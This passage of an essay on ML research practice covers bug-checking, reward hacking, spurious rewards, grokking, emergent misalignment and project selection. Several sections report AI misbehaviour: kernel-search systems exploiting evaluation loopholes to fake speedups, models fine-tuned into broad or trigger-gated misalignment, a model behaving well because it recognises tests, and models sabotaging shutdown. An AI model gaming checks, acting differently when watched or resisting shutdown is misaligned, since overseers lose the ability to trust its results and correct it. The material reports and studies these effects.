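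For the shuffling test, the company would shuffle the labels of all 10,000 messages before any other processing, then run everything as usual. The text would no longer predict the label, so the classifier shouldn't do noticeably better than 70%. If it still reached 90%, it would have to be getting the labels some other way. But shuffling gives each copy of a duplicated message its own random label, so this check won't detect messages that appear in both the training and test data.

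Karpathy has a more specific test for information that ends up in the wrong place. He replaces the loss with a number that depends only on the output for one example, then computes which inputs affect it. If another example's input has any effect, the code is mixing examples. The same method can show whether a language model's prediction depends on tokens that should still be hidden from it, as in the off-by-one bug.

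Checking the starting loss takes seconds, while an independent reimplementation can take weeks, so it makes sense to save reimplementation for results that have passed the quicker checks. The person doing it should work from a written description of the method, because someone who copies the original code may copy the bug too.

### Speedups that were too large

In February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer. The system used language models to turn ordinary machine learning code into CUDA kernels, small programs that run on Nvidia's graphics processors, and then searched for faster versions. Sakana claimed speedups of 10 to 100 times. Outsiders failed to verify the speedups, and *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) was updated on 24 February. By then the company had admitted that the system had found a memory exploit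 in the evaluation code and had sometimes avoided the correctness check.

KernelBench is a benchmark that was supposed to reward a kernel for being fast only if its output was correct. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update to the benchmark, explains how a kernel that computes nothing can pass. The evaluation first runs a trusted version of the program, which leaves the correct answer in memory. If it then reads the kernel's output from the same place, it gets that answer and marks the kernel as correct. The kernel is also extremely fast because it did no work. This is reward hacking, or scoring well in a way that the task's designer did not intend.

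A researcher can catch some of these cases without reading the code, by calculating the hardware's maximum speed. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes about 2 × 4,096³, or 137 billion, operations. Nvidia's H100 processor can do at most about 990 trillion a second at the precision used in the lab's example, so the multiplication takes at least 0.138 milliseconds. If the standard program takes 0.3 milliseconds, a kernel that actually does the multiplication can be at most about 2.2 times as fast, so a 50-fold speedup must be an error.

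Some of the benchmark's tasks also had shortcuts that gave correct answers. One type of task converted a list of *n* numbers into shares that add up to 1, then took their average. The average is always 1/*n*, so a kernel could return that number without reading the input. Testing the kernel on new inputs of the same size wouldn't reveal the shortcut.

Sakana's researchers examined the problem in a follow-up paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). They ran a new version of their system on 200 KernelBench tasks and got an average speedup of 3.13 times. When they left out the tasks with loopholes, the average fell to 1.49 times. Some kernels had shown false speedups of 50 to 120 times. The system still seemed to make programs faster, but by much less than it had first appeared to.

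An automated search makes such errors more likely than in the calculation above. If each kernel has a 1% chance of exploiting a loophole, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts will do so, and the search will probably select it because it looks fastest. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) allows for this when comparing its results with Sakana's archive of about 30,000 kernels. For each problem, the researchers reviewed the fastest kernel listed as correct. If it exploited a loophole in the test or only called existing library functions, they rejected it and reviewed the next fastest.

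### Gains from random rewards

The 2025 dispute over random rewards is harder to settle, because other researchers could reproduce the surprising result. In reinforcement learning for mathematics, a model usually gets a reward of 1 for each correct answer and 0 for each wrong one, and training makes rewarded answers more likely. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, assigned the rewards at random instead. The model Qwen2.5-Math-7B still gained 21.4 percentage points on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 problems, only 7.7 points less than the 29.1 it gained with correct rewards.

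Random rewards should have no consistent effect. The training method compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same question. When a coin toss decides the reward, right and wrong answers are equally likely to beat the average, so the updates that make any answer more or less likely should cancel out in the long run.

Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping, which limits how far a token's probability can move in one update. Suppose the limit is 20% in either direction. For a token with a probability of 0.9, the upper limit would be 1.08, which no probability can reach, so only the lower limit of 0.72 has any effect. Clipping therefore blocks some decreases in the probability of likely tokens but no increases, which strengthens the model's existing habits. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing computer code without running it, and the share of its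 answers that did this rose from 65% to over 90%. Random rewards often failed to help models from other families, such as Llama 3 and OLMo 2.

Another explanation is that the starting score was too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu reviewed seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, and compared their starting scores with official or standardized results. *Spurious Rewards* reported a score of about 49% on MATH-500 for the untrained model, while Chandak and colleagues cite about 64%. Measured from 64%, the gain from random rewards would have been about 7 points, not 21. That comparison may be unfair too, since better evaluation settings could also raise the score after training. Settling the question would require testing the model before and after training with the same settings. The *Spurious Rewards* team reports in *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*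 that a deliberately irrelevant prompt improved the model's score by 19.4% over its default prompt, which shows that the original score was sensitive to how they asked the questions.

The test problems may also have been in the model's training data. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It completed 54.6% of the problems word for word, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1-8B. On a newer benchmark, it completed none. They then generated random arithmetic problems that could not have been in the training data, and only correct rewards gave steady improvement on those. These results are strong evidence that Qwen had memorized part of the benchmark, but weaker evidence that memorization caused the whole gain, because long arithmetic differs from MATH-500 problems and may call for different ways of reasoning.

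More recent work has not settled the question. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that its training data do not overlap with Qwen's, and that clipped training under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's answers are. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained OLMo 2 with random rewards on strings of random tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the tokens came with instructions to solve a maths problem, and Qwen and Llama models showed the same pattern. The paper suggests that the instructions bring out useful behaviour the model already has, and that some random updates then reinforce it. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews the competing explanations and considers the question open, partly because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping. It also notes that the gains from random rewards largely vanished on AIME 2025, a newer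 set of competition problems.

Whatever the cause, a 20-point gain in this model's MATH-500 score does not show that a new training method's reward teaches mathematics, because rewards assigned at random raised the score as much.

Contamination of this kind is a form of data leakage, which misled researchers well before language models. In 2023 Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan surveyed leakage in science that uses machine learning and found reports of it in 17 fields, affecting about 300 papers. In research on predicting civil wars, complex models had seemed to beat logistic regression by a wide margin, but the advantage disappeared once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors.

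### Checking the results one likes

Researchers often apply this rule only when a new method loses to the baseline. If the method wins, they start writing the paper without searching for a bug.

Checking disappointing results more closely than good ones can create a bias even when bugs are equally likely to help or hurt. Suppose a team tests 100 methods that have no effect. Bugs add five points to the scores of ten methods and subtract five points from the scores of another ten. The team investigates disappointing results, so it finds eight of the ten bugs that lowered scores but only two of the ten that raised them. Eight methods still falsely look better than the baseline, and two falsely look worse.

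A bug in the baseline is especially easy to miss, because it makes the new method look better. Bugs can also cancel each other out. *Training neural networks*, a set of slides adapted from Dmytro Mishkin's, tells students to ask whether a bug in one function might compensate for a bug in another. If so, fixing only one could lower the score, and a researcher who judges the fix by the score might undo it.

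Checking failures too little is also a mistake, because a bug can hide a real effect. With the better pilot described earlier, which detected 80% of sound ideas, one failure lowered an idea's chance of being sound from 30% to 8%. If there is also a 20% chance that broken code hides any effect, one failure lowers the idea's chance only to about 14%. A researcher who tests the code first can drop a failed idea with more confidence.

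The remedy is to choose the checks before seeing the result and apply them to every method, including the baseline. Karpathy makes a concrete prediction at each step and investigates if the outcome differs. Writing the prediction down makes it harder to decide afterwards that a strange score was expected all along.

Wen and colleagues describe a stricter version at Amazon. Their system, Plumbline, checks the training software for newly released models, and in five models and three frameworks it found 61 problems, 32 of them silent. An AI agent chooses which checks to run but can't change the rules for passing. One check compares the gradients, the numbers that determine each adjustment to the network, with those from a trusted implementation. If *g* is the list of gradients for one part of the network and *g*ᵣ is the trusted list, the relative difference is

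*s* = ‖*g* − *g*ᵣ‖ / ‖*g*ᵣ‖,

where ‖ ‖ is the length of the list as a vector. The software fails if *s* is more than four times the normal noise. To measure the noise, they look at how much two identical runs differ and how much rounding changes the trusted result, then take the larger figure. If those are 0.5% and 1%, the limit is 4%.

A tolerance like this could let a real bug through. Where that is a risk, they add a deliberate error to a copy of the data and require the check to catch it. If a check can't finish, they record the result as inconclusive, not as a pass. They don't estimate how many problems the system missed.

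No list of checks is complete, and a surprising result often suggests a new check. The team should then run that check on the baseline and on earlier results it had accepted.

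## When is a surprising result a discovery?

Some surprising results survive every check for bugs and luck. In the three cases below, researchers had found something new, the first two times by accident.

### Learning long after memorizing

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) wanted to study how neural networks generalize, using simple data they could generate themselves. In *Grokking*, they trained a small network on equations in arithmetic modulo 97, where numbers wrap around after 96, so that 95 + 4 = 2. They represented each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 comes after 4. In one experiment, they trained the network on half of the 9,312 possible divisions and tested it on the other half.

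A neural network got nearly all its training equations right within 1,000 steps, but did no better than chance on equations it hadn't seen. Researchers usually stop a run at that point. This one continued, and accuracy on the unseen equations started to rise after about 100,000 steps and was nearly perfect by about a million. The team that ran the experiment called this delayed generalization "grokking".

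Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?* (2024) quotes a talk in which Power said the team had been lucky, "and by lucky, I mean forgetful". The magazine adds that a team member went on vacation and forgot to stop the training. Power's words support the claim that it was an accident, but the vacation detail comes from the magazine's retelling and is best treated as an anecdote.

An obvious mundane explanation is leakage. When the operation is addition, a training equation such as 3 + 5 = 8 gives away 5 + 3 = 8 in the test. But swapping the numbers in a division changes the answer, so this shortcut can't explain the result above. The network also never generalized on *x*³ + *xy*² + *y* within the allotted steps, even when it trained on 95% of the equations. If the code had been leaking answers, the score should have been high there too.

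Power and colleagues repeated each experiment with at least three random seeds and found they could control the delay. For one operation, when the network trained on 25–30% of the equations, removing another 1% made generalization take 40–50% longer. At that rate, generalization would take five to eight times as long after removing 5%. With plenty of data, training and test accuracy rose together. With weight decay, which shrinks all the network's adjustable numbers slightly at each step, the network needed less than half as much data as with most other changes they tried.

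Nanda then worked out what such a network had learned. Nanda, in *Interlude*, describes this as the first result of independent research he began after leaving Anthropic. His network, which added numbers modulo 113, had arranged them around a circle. If the number *a* is at angle α and *b* is at angle β, their sum is at α + β, and

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β.

A similar formula gives the sine. Going past a full turn brings the angle back to the start, just as modular addition requires.

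As he explained to Quanta Magazine, the network first memorizes the answers while slowly building this general method. Weight decay and similar penalties favour the general method because it is simpler. Test accuracy jumps once the network has discarded the memorized answers, although the change inside the network is gradual. A team at MIT later found networks that used the circle in a different way. The two methods and their variants accounted for only about 40% of the networks the team trained, and it could not decipher the rest.

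The delay also occurs in much simpler models. *Grokking in Linear Estimators* (2023) found it in linear models, where the test error simply falls more slowly than the training error. In *To Grok Grokking* (2026), Xu, Vardi and Safran proved that it occurs in a form of linear regression with weight decay, and showed that changing the hyperparameters can lengthen or remove it. So the delay alone doesn't show that a network has learned a general principle. The evidence for that comes from examining the network's internal workings, as Nanda did.

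### Broad harm from narrow training

In February 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues reported that fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Evans described the discovery in an interview with Filan (2025). The team had been testing whether models can describe their own behaviour. They fine-tuned one to write code with security flaws without telling the user, then asked it about itself. It answered that it sometimes wrote vulnerable code. When the researchers asked how aligned it was, it gave itself a low score, 40 out of 100 according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025).

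Betley wondered whether the model really was misaligned and tried some open-ended questions. Asked whom it would invite to dinner, the model sometimes chose the architects of the Holocaust. Quanta Magazine also reports that Betley's wife, a computer scientist, had suggested asking for a napalm recipe, and that the model refused. Evans was sceptical at first. He thought the fine-tuning might have broken the model, so that it was producing random answers and some of them happened to be harmful. The team tested this and several other dull explanations:

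| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o already gave such answers | Thousands of answers from the original model | Almost none were misaligned |
| Fine-tuning damaged the model | A test of general knowledge | A small drop in score |
| Any training on code has this effect | Almost the same requests, answered with secure code | At most 1–2% misaligned |
| Fine-tuning only removed the model's refusals | A model fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests | Very few misaligned answers to ordinary questions |

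The researchers could also switch the effect on and off. They trained a model to write insecure code when the prompt contained a trigger and secure code otherwise. It was misaligned only when the trigger was present.

The headline rate was 20%, but it came from eight questions picked because they produced interesting answers. On a larger set the team chose in advance, the rate was about 6%, which is a better estimate for ordinary open-ended questions.

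Evans suspects the fine-tuning made the assistant's character more malicious. A malicious assistant is more likely to write insecure code without warning the user, so this change would help the model fit the training data. The model had little chance to memorize the 6,000 examples, because they were varied and it saw each one only once.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, tested whether the effect was specific to code. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance, with three seeds per dataset. Bad advice in every area produced broad misalignment, while correct answers to the same kinds of question did not. They also produced misalignment with reinforcement learning.

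They also used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o's activations before and after fine-tuning. They narrowed 2.1 million latents down to ten that strongly affected misalignment. The strongest seemed to represent a toxic character. Steering GPT-4o towards it caused misalignment, and steering misaligned models away from it suppressed the effect. In some cases this latent revealed misalignment before the usual test questions did. This is better evidence for sparse autoencoders than the probing experiments provided, because nobody had to label the concept in advance.

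### How well emergent misalignment has held up

Later work confirmed the effect but narrowed the claim. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o, then fine-tuned 12 open models on both secure and insecure code, with two seeds each. Only two of the 12 became significantly more misaligned with both seeds, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. This dependence on size may be specific to insecure code, since the paper also cites a study in which a 32-billion-parameter model reached about 42% misalignment after training on medical data.

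They found that misalignment appeared late in training, after the models had learned an average of 93% of the coding task. This is hard to reconcile with Evans's account, in which learning to write insecure code drives the change and the pressure disappears once the model always writes it. The finding also suggests stopping training early as a practical remedy. In five of the seven runs that became misaligned, this would have prevented the misalignment while keeping at least 90% of task performance.

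The measured rate also depends heavily on the scoring. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, scored the same answers with different judge models and thresholds, and got rates from 3.7% to 12.9%. When they fine-tuned a small model on harmless data about unpopular artistic tastes, about 5.9% of its coherent answers counted as misaligned, which matches the original result for insecure code. The two studies used different models and scoring, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but a 6% rate means little without a matched control.

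*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) included controls for 12 of its 13 datasets, pairing the same prompts with good answers. Misalignment in the controls was close to zero across eight open models, although each model had only one training run per dataset. The paper also reports that models with nearly the same overall misalignment rate could misbehave in different ways.

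The cause of emergent misalignment is still in dispute. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found latents for deception and manipulation in four open models, and increasing individual latents produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. The researchers traced these latents to web pages with stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those pages did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on artificial questions and answers based on the same content did. Harmful content alone therefore doesn't seem to be enough, and its form may matter too.

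### An error that falls twice

Textbooks used to teach that as a model gets more parameters, its test error falls and then rises, because a large model starts to fit the noise in its training data. Yet neural networks with far more parameters than examples often worked well. In 2019, Belkin and colleagues set out to reconcile theory with practice and showed that the error can fall again if the model keeps growing. They called this pattern double descent. Jeffares and van der Schaar point out in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) that others had noticed it earlier.

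Linear regression can show that double descent isn't just a fault in someone's neural network code. Suppose there are *n* training examples with *p* random, normally distributed inputs each. If several sets of coefficients fit the data perfectly, the program picks the smallest. Noise in the training labels then adds an expected squared error, in units of the noise variance, of

*p*/(*n* − *p* − 1) when *p* < *n* − 1, and *n*/(*p* − *n* − 1) when *p* > *n* + 1.

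With 100 examples, this is about 1 for 50 inputs, 98 for 98, 100 for 102 and about 1 again for 200. When *p* is close to *n*, the model has barely enough coefficients to fit every noisy example, and they often have to be very large. With many more inputs than examples, the model can fit the examples with small coefficients.

The formula also makes a stranger prediction, that more data can make the model worse. With 150 inputs, increasing the number of examples from 100 to 148 raises the error from about 2 to 148. Nakkiran and colleagues reported in 2019 that more data can also make neural networks worse.

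Jeffares and van der Schaar explain that suitable regularization, meaning weight decay or another method that limits overfitting, removes the second descent. This may be why studies of large language models generally don't find it.

### From an anomaly to a finding

These three effects are convincing because other groups found them in other models and researchers could strengthen or remove them by changing a suspected cause. The gains from random rewards only partly meet these criteria, because they often did not appear outside the Qwen family.

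Gupta and colleagues describe how some models sabotaged attempts to shut them down, even when the prompt told them to allow it. A later investigation found that much of this apparent self-preservation had a mundane explanation: ambiguous instructions and the incentive to finish the task.

The advice to distrust surprises and the advice to pursue them begin with the same checks, so they conflict less than they seem to. Evans's team had to train a model on secure code to find out whether its result was an artefact, and the same experiment showed that the flaws in the original, insecure code mattered.

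A researcher can turn this into a procedure with a time limit, such as a working week. Suppose the complaint classifier was trained only on English messages but is 85% accurate on Spanish ones, where always answering "not a complaint" would be 70% accurate.

1. **Reproduce it (one day).** Retrain with three new seeds, test on new Spanish messages and read 50 of them. If they contain English phrases copied from a web form, that may be the whole explanation.
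2. **Vary one factor (two days).** Remove any English words and test again. Then repeat the fine-tuning on a network whose original training text contained almost no Spanish. If the classifier relies on Spanish it already knew, the second change should remove most of the effect.
3. **Predict a new case (two days).** Write down which other languages should work, based on how common they were in the original text, and then test them. A prediction that could easily have failed is more convincing than another Spanish test.

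The researcher should stop if a step fails, and otherwise decide at the end of the week whether to make this a project. The limit would need to be longer when a single training run takes days.

Most anomalies shouldn't take the full week. If 40% pass the first step and half of those pass the second, the average time per anomaly is 1 + 0.4 × 2 + 0.2 × 2 = 2.2 days. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many anomalies are real discoveries. If one in 20 is, and real effects always pass, each discovery takes an average of 44 days of checking. If one in 100 is, each takes 220 days.

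A real effect may still not deserve much research. Jeffares and van der Schaar argue that grokking and double descent rarely appear in practical applications, and that explaining them in isolation may be no more useful than solving a puzzle. They would rather use such effects to test broad theories of how networks learn. They make the same argument about the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a large network contains a small one that could have learned the task equally well on its own. At three major conferences in 2024, 389 accepted papers mentioned at least one of the three. There is a stronger case for studying emergent misalignment, because companies routinely fine-tune models before using them.

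Nobody knows how often investigating an anomaly leads to a discovery. Researchers seldom write up an odd result that turned out to be a bug after three months of work, so the published cases are nearly all successes. Missed discoveries are just as hard to count. Evans, for example, thinks emergent misalignment wasn't hard to find and that others could have found it earlier, possibly in the original GPT-4.

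## Should a project start from a goal or from an idea?

Researchers who follow up an anomaly choose their next project based on a result they already have. Schulman prefers to choose the desired outcome first. In goal-driven research, the researcher picks something AI systems can't yet do and tries existing methods on it before developing better ones. Idea-driven research starts from a published method that could be improved. The two overlap because any improvement serves the general aims of its field. Schulman therefore uses "goal" to mean an aim that is more specific than the field's and closer to making something work for the first time than to making it work better.

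His main objection to idea-driven research is duplication, since people around the world read the same papers and have similar ideas. Suppose 50 groups read a paper, and each has a 5% chance of starting the same follow-up. A group that starts it has a 92% chance (1 − 0.95^49) of competing with at least one other. If only five groups could think of the project, the chance would be 19%.

Schulman also expects a goal to lead researchers to questions that nobody else is asking, which allows larger advances. He finds goals more motivating during a long project because he can imagine what success would look like. A team can also divide the work towards a goal, whereas he thinks idea-driven research suits one or two people. A popular goal, such as topping a well-known benchmark, doesn't protect against duplicating other people's work.

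### From knots to running robots

Schulman spent the first half of his doctorate trying to get robots to handle soft objects such as rope and clothes. His adviser, Pieter Abbeel, had set this goal for the lab, but Schulman himself decided to start with tying knots and have the robot learn from human demonstrations. One of several unexpected problems was trajectory optimization (calculating a good path for the robot's movements). His work on that became the most influential product of the knot-tying project.

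For the second half, he wanted a simulated humanoid to learn to run from scratch by reinforcement learning. He chose policy gradient methods because they seemed the easiest to analyse and he was already strong in optimization. These methods adjust the network that selects the actions so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. The humanoid eventually ran, and the work produced two algorithms, TRPO (trust region policy optimization) and GAE (generalized advantage estimation). TRPO limits how far the network's behaviour can move in one update, because a big change based on noisy data can ruin that behaviour. GAE estimates how much better an action was than the network's usual behaviour, and accepts some bias in exchange for less noise.

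Meanwhile, the AI company DeepMind had shown that its program DQN could learn to play Atari video games. DQN used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each possible action and picks the best, and many researchers rushed to improve it. Schulman had already tried Q-learning and decided that it didn't suit locomotion, so he stayed with policy gradients. He later developed PPO (proximal policy optimization). PPO can limit its updates by clipping, which may explain the gains from random rewards. Other researchers later used PPO to train language models from human feedback, a very different task from teaching robots to run.

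This is one successful researcher's account of his own career, so it can't show how many students with equally clear goals got nowhere. It does show that a goal can be useful even if the plan is wrong, since Schulman did not set out to work on trajectory optimization but might never have reached it without working on rope.

Schulman warns against taking a goal too literally, because there is usually some uninteresting way to reach it. If the goal is to catch complaints in a language with no labelled messages, the company could hire a translator to read every message. That might be the best decision for the company, but other researchers would learn nothing from it. He made only a few simple adjustments to the humanoid's rewards to get the first signs of progress, and kept them from affecting the algorithm. When he later tested algorithms on video games, he checked that each idea could apply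 equally well to robotics.

### Objectives that hide the route

In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015), AI researchers Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman argue against setting ambitious objectives. They say the stepping stones to a great achievement rarely resemble it, so anyone who judges each step by its closeness to the objective will reject the steps that matter. The first electronic computers depended on vacuum tubes, but the engineers who developed the tubes weren't trying to build a computer. On a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing among random variations, Stanley got a car from a picture of an alien face. The eyes became the wheels, but someone looking for a car would have had no reason to pick the face.

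Stanley and Lehman also ran simulations in which robots navigated a maze. Rewarding the robots for getting closer to the exit tended to lead them into dead ends, while rewarding them for reaching new places usually got them out. But a maze is small, and the dead ends were designed to make distance to the exit misleading. Research offers far more new things to try than anyone could test, and most are useless, so someone still has to judge which are interesting. Stanley and Lehman accept that objectives work well for modest aims.

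Trajectory optimization partly fits their argument because it was useful beyond the work on knots that led to it. But Schulman found it while pursuing an objective, and he could recognize it as a step because the problem it solved was blocking his progress. Their argument is more convincing as a case against rejecting every side route that seems far from the goal than as a case against having a goal.

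In *How I select alignment research projects*, Perez says he sometimes starts from a problem and looks for an approach, and sometimes starts from something that seems to work and considers what it is good for as he goes. He calls the second, bottom-up approach "probably underrated" in alignment research. He has seen junior researchers in the field spend a month or more reading and deciding what to do when they could have run a first experiment in an hour.

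For one project at DeepMind, he needed hard questions to test ways of supervising AI when people don't know the answers. He searched through large sets of Google queries, but most were factual. A colleague suggested asking a language model to write the questions, and the results were so good that the project changed direction that week. The project became a paper on using language models to find inputs that make other language models misbehave.

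A commenter on the interview called this a recipe for "very mediocre projects", because if an idea is easy and widely discussed, somebody else would probably have done something similar. Perez replied that his approach makes sense only if good research agendas already exist and too few people are carrying them out, and that someone who thinks the field mainly lacks good ideas should start from the problem. He also thinks the pure bottom-up approach works less well for junior researchers without a mentor, and when the uncertainty isn't empirical. Before the sleeper agents project, which studied hidden behaviour that survives safety training, his colleague Evan Hubinger spent a week just thinking about what kind of failure to demonstrate.

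Perez's main safeguard is a two-page document on the problem, a possible solution and the experiments, which he sends to people whose views he respects. The most useful reply is often that the project wouldn't matter much even if it succeeded completely.

Hamming argued that a problem is important only if there is a reasonable way to attack it, so both goals and ideas matter in choosing a project. He observed that most great scientists keep 10 to 20 important problems in mind while they look for an attack, and pursue a new idea when it bears on one of them. Whether a distant goal passes his test depends on what counts as a reasonable attack, which interpretability researchers disagreed about in 2025.

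### Pragmatic and ambitious interpretability

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains why Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which includes Nanda, stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks. The team now picks a "North Star", a nearer goal that would help advanced AI turn out well, and then a proxy task that it can test on today's models. Success on a good proxy task would convince the researcher that they were closer to the North Star.

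The team's main example comes from Anthropic. When Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become better at recognizing tests and was behaving well to pass them. Researchers led by Jack Lindsey computed a direction in the model's activations that represented this evaluation awareness. When they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%. The North Star here would be to stop models from acting differently when tested, and the proxy task is to suppress that behaviour in one current model. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, not from a sparse autoencoder.

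Subtracting the direction could also have caused bad behaviour that the model wouldn't otherwise show. The DeepMind team doubts this happened but thinks it is important to check. More generally, a method can succeed on a proxy task but miss the goal. For example, a lie detector could score well by catching only models that write "I should lie now".

The team pivoted after being disappointed with its work on sparse autoencoders in 2024. It had found designs with a smaller reconstruction error but couldn't say what the improvement meant, and it says it learned far more from practical tasks.

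The DeepMind team still makes room for curiosity, aiming for two weeks of free exploration. It then looks for a proxy task that would confirm the findings, and recommends at most one extension. Lindsey finds such tasks useful at the end of a project but not much help during it. Researchers he supervised on one project spent a month or two on the vague question of what a chatbot's "Assistant" character is before they found a direction in the activations that seemed to represent it. He thinks starting with proxy tasks might have led nowhere. The DeepMind team attributes his group's success partly to excellent taste and partly to early access to new models, where there is plenty to find, and doubts that most readers have these advantages.

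Gao (2025), in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, defends the goal of fully understanding networks. He argues that different explanations can predict the same behaviour. A scheming model might behave just like one that isn't scheming, and understanding its internals could show which it is. He compares this to finding a bug with a debugger, which shows the program's state directly, instead of printing a few values at a time. He also argues that future AI will probably be very different from current models, and that someone who knows why a safety method works has a better chance of predicting when it will stop working.

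Gao agrees that researchers need feedback, but thinks the ambitious goal provides it. One test is to explain when each feature of a network becomes active, replace the real activations with the ones the explanations predict, and see whether the network performs as well. Another is to identify a circuit, the set of parts responsible for a behaviour, and check that the behaviour persists when the rest of the network is disabled.

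In 2022, researchers explained one simple behaviour with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, components that move information between tokens. Each head has 64 channels, so the circuit has over 1,500. Gao and his colleagues have since explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But they trained new models to be simple inside, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

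Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests Gao knows of, so researchers have to use weaker ones. Better scores on a weak test may not mean that anyone is closer to full understanding, so the ambitious approach could run into the same problem the DeepMind team had with reconstruction error. Gao concedes that full understanding might be impossible, but thinks the potential benefit justifies trying. A commenter who likes most of this work objects that no person could keep all the details of a large model in mind. Even answering one question with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the model.

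Both sides have goals in Schulman's sense, and both want measurable progress. They differ on whether a result should count before it helps with a practical task. A commenter on the DeepMind post doubts that Newton or Darwin could have predicted the uses of their theories. The DeepMind team accepts that undirected work may produce the most important breakthroughs, but thinks too many researchers already prefer it. This argument is about what the next researcher should do, so some people could still pursue the ambitious goal. Neither side has counted how many researchers take each approach, and the DeepMind team says it can't easily tell whether ambitious work is overcrowded.

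### What career data can show

Liu, Dehmamy and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the onset of hot streaks across artistic, cultural, and scientific careers*, studied 2,128 artists, 4,337 film directors and 20,040 scientists. A hot streak is a period in which someone's works have unusually high impact, which for scientists they measured by citations over ten years. To measure how widely someone's work was spread over topics, they used

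*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ / ln *n*,

where *p*ᵢ is the share of works on topic *i* and *n* is the number of works. Six papers on six topics give 1, three papers on each of two topics give 0.39, and six papers on one topic give 0. For the chemist John Fenn, *H* was 0.55 before his hot streak and 0.25 during it, when he concentrated on the work that won him a Nobel Prize in 2002.

People tended to explore before a hot streak and focus once it began. For scientists, a hot streak was 19.2% more likely than the baseline to start at a change from exploring to focusing, so a baseline chance of 10% would become about 12%. The chance was below the baseline when scientists explored without focusing afterwards, or focused without exploring first. The topic scientists settled on was less likely to be the newest, most cited or most popular of those they had explored.

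Liu and colleagues call the effect modest and the evidence correlational, and their data cover only people with long careers. Success may cause the focus, since a scientist who makes an important discovery will naturally keep working on it. The streaks are also uncertain. *Mid-career pitfall of consecutive success in science* (2024) reports that the statistical model often identifies a streak where there is no run of papers in the top 10%. The data also don't show whether a scientist was pursuing a goal or an idea, since either could involve one topic or many.

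Moving to a new topic also risks lower impact. *The pivot penalty in research* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, 2025) found that impact falls steeply the further researchers move from their earlier work. According to Nature Asia, its main analysis covered 25.8 million papers and 1.7 million US patents. Researchers who were already struggling may be more likely to move, which could explain part of the result. But the pattern also appeared during the COVID-19 pandemic, when an outside event led many people to change topic. Papers on COVID-19 had more impact in general, but less when they were written by researchers from more distant fields. This suggests choosing goals that use existing skills, as Schulman did when he applied his knowledge of optimization to reinforcement learning.

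### Are researchers' questions too narrow?

Carnehl and Schneider (2021), in *A Quest for Knowledge*, use a mathematical model instead of data. They place all questions on a line, with similar answers close together. At a distance *d* beyond the last known answer, the best guess has a variance of *d*. Between two known answers a distance *X* apart, the variance is only *d*(*X* − *d*)/*X*. Society acts on a guess only if its variance is below some limit *q*, and then gains 1 − variance/*q*. Adding up these gains over all questions, a discovery at distance *d* beyond the last known answer is worth

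*d* − *d*²/(6*q*), for *d* up to 4*q*.

If *q* is 1, the discovery is worth 0.83 at a distance of 1, 1.33 at 2 and 1.5 at 3, which is the maximum. Beyond that, it leaves too much uncertainty in the gap, and its value falls to 1.15 at a distance of 6. A given chance of success takes more effort when the variance is higher, so researchers choose a distance between 2 and 3. In this sense their questions are too narrow. Carnehl and Schneider also conclude that researchers fail too often.

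A more distant discovery can help the next researcher. Once someone has answered the question at 6, the one at 3 lies between two known answers. Its variance falls from 3 to 1.5, which halves the cost of any given chance of answering it, and the value of its answer rises from 1.5 to 1.85. But answering the question at 6 first is expensive, and most of the benefit comes later, so it is worthwhile only if society is patient and research is neither too cheap nor too costly. If research cost nothing, answering the question at 3 and then the one at 6 would give the same two answers, and society would benefit sooner.

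These conclusions depend on the model's assumptions that all questions matter equally, that researchers are rewarded only for the immediate value of a discovery, and that later researchers learn nothing from failed attempts. The model can explain why sensible people might choose narrow questions, but it doesn't show whether machine learning researchers do so or which distant question they should try. It also gives funders a stronger reason to support leaps than it gives researchers to attempt them, because the person who makes the leap takes the risk and later researchers get much of the benefit.

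## Should one read the literature first or think first?

A researcher has to know what others have already answered to judge whether a question is new, and that usually means reading. Schulman and Hamming both recommend reading, but Schulman wants a steady programme of it, while Hamming wants researchers to work on a problem themselves before they look up anyone's answer.

### The case for reading

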